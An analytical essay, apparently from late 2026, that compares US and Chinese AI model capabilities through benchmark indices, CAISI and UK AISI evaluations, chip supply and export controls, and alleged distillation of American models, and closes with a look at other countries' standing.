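| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 was within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics contests and six points behind on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions. It was 34 points behind on PortBench and 33 points behind on ARC-AGI-2, both withheld tests. The fairest comparison is probably within software engineering, where the gap was 7 points on the public benchmark and 34 on PortBench.

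I think the difficulty of the withheld tests is a simpler explanation for DeepSeek's weaker results on them than training for the public exam. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same profile, with 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. The largest gap in the table, 39 points, is also on a test that CAISI does not count as withheld, CTF-Archive-Diamond, which consists of 285 difficult security challenges from a platform that Arizona State University developed. (DeepSeek's 32% there is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and inferred the rest.)

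Weaker models fall further behind stronger ones on hard tasks, whether or not developers have seen the questions. Training on public questions may have widened the gap, but these results cannot show by how much.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI combines the results with a simple version of Item Response Theory, the method behind Epoch's index. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the probability that the model solves the task is

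$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

Epoch's formula also has a slope for each benchmark. CAISI leaves it out and so assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI fitted its version to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

The formula becomes easier to use with odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A model's odds on a task are $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$, so when models A and B attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out:

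$$\frac{\text{odds of A}}{\text{odds of B}} = e^{\theta_A - \theta_B}$$

CAISI reports abilities on an Elo-like scale on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a difference of 460 points:

$$10^{460/400} \approx 14$$

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are therefore about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, a 93% chance. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 61% of the time.

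Whole benchmarks show a smaller difference than this. If all the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were equally difficult, the formula would predict a score of 92% for GPT-5.5 based on DeepSeek V4's 46%, but GPT-5.5 scored 79%. One reason is that benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose both models always solve a third of the tasks, neither ever solves another third, and DeepSeek V4 solves half of the rest. DeepSeek V4 would then score 50% and GPT-5.5 only 64%. Another reason is that a single ability score poorly describes a model that is stronger in some subjects than in others. DeepSeek V4 ties with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest but trails it by 39 points in security.

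CAISI converts points to months by plotting the scores of each country's best released models against their release dates and fitting a trend line for each country. DeepSeek V4's 800 points put it roughly level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. The American frontier gained around 460 points in those months, which means the odds of solving a task tripled about every three and a half months.

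On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own technical report, V4 looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. But on CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 scores 999, which means its odds of solving any given task are about three times V4's. V4 therefore looks two months behind on DeepSeek's choice of tests and eight months behind on CAISI's. This difference doesn't prove that DeepSeek cherry-picked its benchmarks, because it could not have included PortBench, which CAISI had not published.

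### Objections to the CAISI estimate

CAISI belongs to the government of one of the two countries being compared. Besides testing capability, its December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking found that the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. The same evaluation, though, reported that the model beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, 93.1% to 91.8%. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4, it used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to check that it was running the model properly. Outsiders can repeat the public tests, but they cannot check PortBench while CAISI keeps it secret.

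The size of the gap also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gives each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. Among the nine benchmarks in the table, this makes ARC-AGI-2 count three times as much as any mathematics contest. In a plain average of the percentages, which is cruder than CAISI's method, DeepSeek V4 scores 63% and GPT-5.5 scores 83% when domains are weighted equally, a gap of 20 points. The gap is 14 points when benchmarks are weighted equally, and 13 when domains are weighted equally but both withheld tests are dropped. DeepSeek V4 is clearly behind under all three schemes, but the eight-month lag would probably shrink under the second and third.

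CAISI responds to the charge of selection by saying that it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not choose tests based on their results. This rules out one kind of bias but does not make the suite neutral, because CAISI already had a good idea where Chinese models were weak. On Cybench, a security benchmark in the earlier evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking had scored 40% and GPT-5 73.5%.

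### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026, CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 on security tasks only. In the main exercise, a model had to carry out a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model on such tasks, reached step 11. K3 finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven.

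A second test, on known flaws in browser software, produced a similar gap. K3 scored about 32% and the leading American models about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

These results are preliminary and cover only security. K3's overall security score rests on a single public benchmark of 41 tasks, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison reflects more capability than customers can get from those models. K3 may be unusually weak at security. The Decoder suggests that it learned partly from the outputs of Anthropic's models, which would contain little advanced security work because Anthropic blocks such requests. I would not infer a similar gap in writing or office work from these tests.

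UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. According to The Decoder, K3's results fit that estimate, although neither institute converted the results into a lag in months.

### The Artificial Analysis index before and after version 5

Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of about ten benchmarks, and replaces benchmarks as they become too easy for models. The gap between two countries on the index can therefore change because of new models or new tests.

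The gap was 6 points on 30 April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In July, Kimi K3 entered in third place with 57 points, three behind Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists six companies with a model above 50 at that time, four American and two Chinese.

New American models then widened the gap before the questions changed much. After a minor update by Artificial Analysis (2026) on 6 August, Claude Opus 5 led with 63 points. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on 1 September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026). K3 was then about nine points behind, if its score had stayed near 57.

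Three days later Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private test sets to 40% and removed GPQA-Diamond, on which the best models were already scoring near the maximum. Moonshot ranked fifth among developers on the new version. ABC News reported that K3 had fallen to ninth place among models by mid-September. That fall followed both a series of American releases and the change of test.

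A change to the index in late October allows a much cleaner comparison, because the same models were scored on both versions. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page lists Moonshot's new model at 55 on version 4.3, in fourth place and three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, which bases 60% of the index on private questions or withheld answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on it and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, so the new test alone widened the gap from 3 points to 12.

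Sridhar Ramaswamy, chief executive of the cloud company Snowflake, asked whether open models had really been catching up or the old tests had leaked, according to VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026). Nathan Lambert, who had put K3 only three to five months behind, said he thought the old ranking had overrated open-weight models.

Leaks explain less of the jump than Ramaswamy's question implies. The gap was widest on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level questions, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, which sets a model research tasks to carry out on a computer. Neither is among the five tests that make up the private 60%, going by the weights that Artificial Analysis lists in its methodology. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 31 points on the first, which carries 10% of the weight, and by 25 on the second, which carries 15%:

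$$0.10 \times 31 + 0.15 \times 25 \approx 6.9$$

More than half of the 12-point gap therefore came from tests that were not private.

Coding tests provide better evidence that keeping tasks private matters. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test, the highest of any model. It later scored 25% on FrontierCode 2.0, whose tasks are private, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 had led FrontierCode in October with 46%. However, the two tests measure different things. FrontierCode measures whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's change, which is a higher standard than passing a set of tests.

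In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, a private test made up of office projects with thousands of source files. It finished just behind Claude Fable 5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It could not have done this merely by memorising public questions.

Difficulty is probably the larger factor. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash within 3% of the best Anthropic model on LiveBench. That month, an updated version of the DeepSeek model scored 32 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. If the gap grows as tasks become harder, American progress toward AGI is weaker evidence of Chinese progress than the public scores suggest, because AGI would have to handle the hard tasks too.

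### The 18-point gap of December

By early December the gap had reached 18 points. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and MiniMax-M4, from the Chinese company MiniMax, scored 47, according to Artificial Analysis' pages *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and *MiniMax-M4*. M4 tied with Kimi K3.1 Pro for the highest score among Chinese models.

The gap between the best American and Chinese scores has grown by 15 points since version 4.3, with nine points due to the new test and six to newer models. 虎嗅's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese technology site, divides the increase the same way, noting that the best American score rose by seven points on version 5 while the best Chinese score rose by one. That one point may not reflect progress, since the same model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went from 46 to 47 after Artificial Analysis updated two of the tests.

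Lower-scoring Chinese developers improved much faster. MiniMax's previous model had scored 19, and Z.ai gained ten points between GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4. The best Chinese score stagnated over about six weeks, which is a short time to judge a trend.

The 18-point gap also depends on how much the tester spends. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task at its maximum setting, while MiniMax-M4 costs $1.74. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort but only 35 at low effort, where it costs about a dollar. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 per task, according to Huxiu (虎嗅), so the American lead is still at least ten points at the price of the best Chinese model.

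Some features of the index favor American models. It is mainly in English, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis uses three judges to limit favoritism toward a judge's own family of models, but none of the three is Chinese. AA-Briefcase makes up only 15% of the index, so bias in the judging could hardly account for 18 points.

Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable, and an 18-point gap does not mean a lag six times as long as a three-point gap did. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a Progress Index, which its *AI 趋势* page describes as an estimate of general capability based on Item Response Theory. On that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American closed model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

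### The estimates together, and the models nobody outside can test

| Source | Date | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index, average Chinese lag | 7 months |
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | Arena text rating | 39 Elo points, or 56% of votes for the American model |
| DeepSeek's figures, as interpreted by CAISI | April 2026 | Benchmarks that DeepSeek selected | About 2 months |
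| CAISI | May 2026 | Benchmarks in five domains, some withheld | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, open-weight models against the frontier | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| UK AISI, reported by The Decoder | Before July 2026 | Open models against the frontier | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 months |
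| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | Simulated network attack of 32 steps | Step 17 against step 28.5 |
| Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | Intelligence Index, version 4 | 3 points |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | LiveBench | About 3% |
| Artificial Analysis | October 2026 | Intelligence Index, version 5 | 12 points |
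| Artificial Analysis | December 2026 | Intelligence Index, version 5 | 18 points |
| EconoTimes | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index | 93 days |

Most estimates of the lag in months fall between four and eight. The shorter ones come from DeepSeek's own selection of tests or from a single strong Moonshot release. None of the estimates in months accounts for the American models released in November, so the current lag could be longer.

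Every row compares models that outsiders can use. CAISI's trend lines, for example, include only publicly released models. The lag between the best models inside the laboratories also depends on how long each side waits before releasing them:

$$\text{internal lag} = \text{public lag} + w_{\text{US}} - w_{\text{China}}$$

Here $w$ is how long a country's leading laboratory has a model before releasing it. If American laboratories waited five months and Chinese ones waited one, a public lag of eight months would mean an internal lag of twelve. If both waited equally long, the two lags would be the same.

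Outsiders do not know either waiting time and have to rely on what companies choose to disclose, such as OpenAI's account of the internal system behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Ryan Lee, head of developer relations at the Chinese company MiniMax, said in December that the company was already working on M4.1. According to IT之家, Lee would not promise that M4.1 would outperform Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had already released, but he expected the gap to narrow.

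## Chips, money, researchers and copied outputs

Test scores measure existing models, so analysts judge who will build the next one by looking at developers' access to chips, electricity, money and researchers. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this argument about chips. It estimates that GPT-4 required about 25,000 chips and cites expert estimates that training could require millions by 2030. If so, a country that cannot get millions of chips will be unable to compete, however good its current models are.

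The United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China, yet by most estimates Chinese models are less than a year behind American ones. Either computing capacity matters less than that difference suggests, or Chinese developers have some way of making up for the shortage.

### Each country's share of the world's AI chips

Researchers measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 design) that would have the same rated processing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's older figure for China, 15% in May 2025, came from a list of known computing clusters, so the two numbers do not show a decline. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the cluster data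 for China are lower bounds, because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

Smuggling makes China's total compute harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, implying a total of about 2 million. Stanford HAI puts the world's capacity at 17.1 million, so China would have about 12%, close to the customs estimate.

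These figures count chips by location, but Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the compute available to China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* counts all the compute Chinese firms can use, wherever it is, and still projects that the United States will have six or seven times as much in 2027.

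### Export controls and how Chinese companies get around them

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces several routes by which the chips probably still arrive, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

Most of the evidence for smuggling is indirect. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as one country recording where goods were made and the other recording where it sent them. The prices are stronger evidence, because Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) calculate in *No Red Flags* that the servers cost $350,000 to $450,000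 each, far too much for ordinary ones. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China.

Individual cases are less clear. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented chips to Alibaba, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of them, according to Grunewald. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

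In December 2025, Washington began allowing sales to China of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026. Beijing was the main obstacle this time, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese approval. The stored chips have about two thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will produce in 2026. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* had calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

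A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 made renting harder. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of a frontier cluster. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule cannot have affected any Chinese model released so far. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement, together with an end to H200 sales, would widen the compute gap in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold.

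### Huawei's chips and China's electricity

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. The table below gives Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's 2026 output. The middle row is the total divided by the number of chips.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

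Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has less than a sixth of the computing power, so its total is under 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. It is using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and with only Chinese-made memory its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them, compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in this area. The largest Chinese sites are still small by American standards. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

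China has an advantage in electricity, since it generates more than twice as much as the United States. Chinese chips use more power for the same work, and cheap electricity makes them affordable to run, but it cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 megawatts for the site's computing equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server needs at most about 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

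### Investment, models, papers and people

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to one. The figures come from Stanford's AI Index, as reproduced on the website *US vs China*. The ratio overstates the difference in total spending because it leaves out China's state guidance funds, through which central and local governments buy stakes in companies. It also leaves out what companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance spend from their own profits, although Google and Microsoft spend more this way. Revenue also suggests a smaller gap. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

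The two countries are much closer in output. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China in 2025. A model can qualify as notable because it advanced the state of the art, because researchers cite it heavily or because many people use it. Each model counts once, however capable it is.

China leads in volume of AI research. It accounted for 23% of the world's AI publications and 70% of the AI patents granted in 2023, according to the 2025 AI Index. The patent figure is weak evidence of a lead because Chinese applicants file fewer than 10% of their patents abroad, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), so most have met only China's own standards. Other inventors also cite American patents more often. Papers are better evidence, but the largest American laboratories now publish little about how they train their best models.

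Which country leads in AI researchers depends on whether one counts where they come from or where they work. In 2022, the American think tank MacroPolo looked at researchers whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. Three years earlier, only 11% had worked in China. Much of the American lead in talent is therefore people who could have worked in China, and that lead has been shrinking.

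All of this better supports the claim that the United States and China are ahead of other countries than any claim that they are level with each other. In a chart based on Epoch's database of notable models, Poleg finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

### Whether compute decides capability

In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later, Moonshot AI, a start-up with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3, which came within months of the best American models. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argued that the whole Western consensus, from export controls to the data-centre boom, rests on the assumption that computing power determines capability.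 She thought a small laboratory with good taste could train a frontier model even if it could not afford to offer it to users. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, agreed that talent and research had made up for much of the shortage of computing power.

Kimi K3 is an imperfect test because outsiders do not know how much compute Moonshot used. Patel pointed out that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing filings also show Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China, although Moonshot disputes the filings. SemiAnalysis's statement was also about the frontier, which K3 did not reach.

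Stronger evidence came from Anthropic, an American company. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same day that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than $10^{26}$ operations in training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that McCandlish's statement is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

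An older pair of models shows how much better methods can save. Meta and DeepSeek both published the numbers needed for the formula $C \approx 6ND$. Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides much of the network into blocks and sends each token through a few of them. Only the active parameters count towards the arithmetic, and the model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

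$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model, used less than a tenth of the compute that Llama used. The companies' own records show a similar gap, with about 31 million chip-hours for Llama and 2.8 million for V3. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 still scored higher on GPQA-Diamond, with 59% against Llama's 51%.

The comparison shows that one country can produce a better model than another with a tenth of the compute, but not that Chinese developers are ten times as efficient as American ones. Meta was not the leading American laboratory, and it had chosen a conventional design that uses every parameter for every token. DeepSeek also had five more months to learn from other developers. Both figures cover only the final training run.

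Anthropic's disclosure also changes what China's chip shortage means. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second at its peak, and large training runs might achieve 30% of that. If one developer could use the whole Horinger site at that rate, a run of $10^{26}$ operations would take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{81{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.3} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds}$$

or about seven weeks. The real figure would probably be higher, since Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and the site has other customers. Still, China clearly has enough chips to train a model of this size. It is much less clear that it has enough for everything else a laboratory does with them.

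The largest of those other uses may be research. Better algorithms come from trying many ideas, and each trial needs compute, which is why Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of the trade-off:

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

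A laboratory with ten times the research compute and equally good staff would progress 2.8 times as fast ($10^{0.45}$). A rival without the extra compute would need 6.6 times as much research labour to keep up. The exponents are rough guesses, but the side with more chips has a substantial advantage in any similar model.

Some improvements also work well only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one four times as efficient. A laboratory that can only do small runs would gain little from it and might not notice that it was worth pursuing.

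Compute also limits how many copies of a finished model a country can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that this is the real American advantage. If both countries had equally good models, the one with ten times the compute could run ten times as many AI workers. A Chinese model isn't necessarily much cheaper to run. Kimi K3 used so many tokens on the Artificial Analysis tests that it cost $0.94 per task, barely less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04.

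National compute totals overstate the American advantage in one respect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that most of the world's AI compute does not go to the leading laboratories. The relevant comparison is between the compute Anthropic or OpenAI has for research and the compute Moonshot or DeepSeek has, but no public source gives both figures. Overall, the evidence suggests that a shortage of compute slows a country down but does not limit what it can build.

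### How distillation works

Chinese laboratories may also save compute by learning from American models. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The process has four steps:

1. The developer collects requests that exercise the skill it wants, such as programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and records the answers, preferably with the reasoning and the use of tools.
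3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the answers that remain.

The last step uses the same method as ordinary pretraining. If $x$ is the request and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the training program adjusts the student to reduce

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

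where $p_S$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token that the student considers 10% likely adds 2.3 to the total, and one it considers 90% likely adds only 0.1. A developer with access to the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which conveys far more per answer. Companies with closed models generally do not reveal those.

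Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, which is uncontroversial. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission, which the American companies' terms of service prohibit.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

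Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, the data attached to requests, and in some cases information from other firms. It published the totals and a description of the kinds of requests, but not the logs, so outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts. The accusation is plausible, since Anthropic can see its own traffic and was willing to name three companies. But Anthropic campaigns for tighter export controls, and its case for them is stronger if Chinese progress depends on American models.

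DeepSeek answered the earlier accusation in September 2025, when its paper on R1 appeared in *Nature*. It said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by those models. This would explain why DeepSeek-V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, which critics had taken as proof of copying. DeepSeek's reply does not address Anthropic's accusation, which came five months later.

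Even if Anthropic's figures are right, copied outputs explain only part of what these companies have achieved. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, about 0.2% of what DeepSeek-V3 trained on. That could teach a model a great deal about planning a programming task, but the model must already have the underlying knowledge. Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind said that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder.

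### What a follower can and cannot do

If Chinese developers do depend on American outputs, they can stay close to the frontier but cannot lead, because they cannot copy a model's answers until they have access to the model. Suppose a Chinese company spends one month collecting answers from a new American model and two months training its own model on them. Its model would come out three months after the American one, no matter how quickly both improve. One would expect copying to produce a small, steady lag, so such a lag is not evidence that the company could have built its model without copying.

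The lag would probably grow if American companies stopped releasing their best models or became better at blocking suspicious accounts. An American company close to AGI might keep its strongest system for internal use, and Chinese developers would then be unable to train their models on its outputs.

Dependence need not be permanent, however. A student model can overtake its teacher if its developer trains it on the best answers from several teachers, then trains it further on problems that a computer can check. Distillation may be the cheapest way for a developer to catch up before it does original work, and Chinese developers already do plenty of original work in some areas.

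### The case for China's own strengths

A shortage of chips pushed Chinese laboratories to economise. According to Somaia, this is why Moonshot built its own computing software, Mooncake. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that owned computing clusters for its trading. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* credits this background for much of the company's success, since such firms are used to running their own data centres and applying machine learning. These skills do not depend on access to American models.

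*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) puts more weight on the number of competitors. The American frontier is largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. If two fail, others can take their place. Strong models also come from unexpected firms. In June 2026, for example, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Within weeks the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

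LongCat is good evidence that China can train a useful model without Nvidia. Its popularity is weaker evidence of capability, because customers on such marketplaces care a lot about price. Having dozens of laboratories helps China find new methods, which spread between companies through papers, open weights and people who change jobs. But it also divides a chip supply that is already about a seventh of the American one. If the next step requires one very large training run, Beijing or the market would have to decide which laboratory gets the chips.

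## Other countries' standing

In late October 2026, five American and eight Chinese developers each had a model that scored higher than the best model from any other country on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. This comparison leaves out South Korea's models, which had no score on the current version of the index. Google DeepMind also complicates the comparison because Google owns it but its headquarters are in London.

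### The best models from third countries

The scores below are from version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index. At the time, the highest-scoring American model was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with 59 points, and the highest-scoring Chinese model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46.

| Country | Model and developer | Score | Behind the best American model | Behind the best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
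| France | Mistral Large 4, from Mistral | 26 | 33 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | K2 Horizon 375B, from the university MBZUAI | 18 | 41 | 28 |
| Canada | Command A+, from Cohere | 6 | 53 | 40 |
| South Korea | Motif 3, from Motif Technologies | None on version 5 | | |
| Israel | Jamba 1.7 Large, from AI21 Labs | None on version 5 | | |
| Japan | No model from the best-known developers | | | |

By early December the best American score had risen to 65 and the best Chinese score to 47. If Mistral Large 4 was still the best French model, France then trailed the United States by 39 points and China by 21.

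Mistral also trails the American companies' cheap models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 28 at $0.15 per task, while Mistral Large 4 scored 26 at $2.06. Sebastian Raschka, who catalogs the designs of AI models, breaks the Mistral model's score down into about 41 for knowledge work, 32 for general questions, 19 for coding and 13 for science.

A 20-point gap can close quickly. Mistral's Medium 3.5 model scores 5 points on Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page, 21 fewer than Large 4. MiniMax-M3 scored 19, less than Mistral Large 4, and MiniMax-M4 later scored 47.

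The gap also looks smaller when measured in months. Mistral Large 4 scored three points more than the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in May CAISI had called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested. France may therefore be only about half a year behind China, which is roughly how far most estimates put China behind the United States. Epoch AI's scores showed a similar gap earlier. When Mistral Medium 3 came out in May 2025, it was about eight months behind the American frontier and three and a half months behind the Chinese one. On this measure, the case for exactly two leaders depends more on the number of strong developers in China than on a large gap between second and third place.

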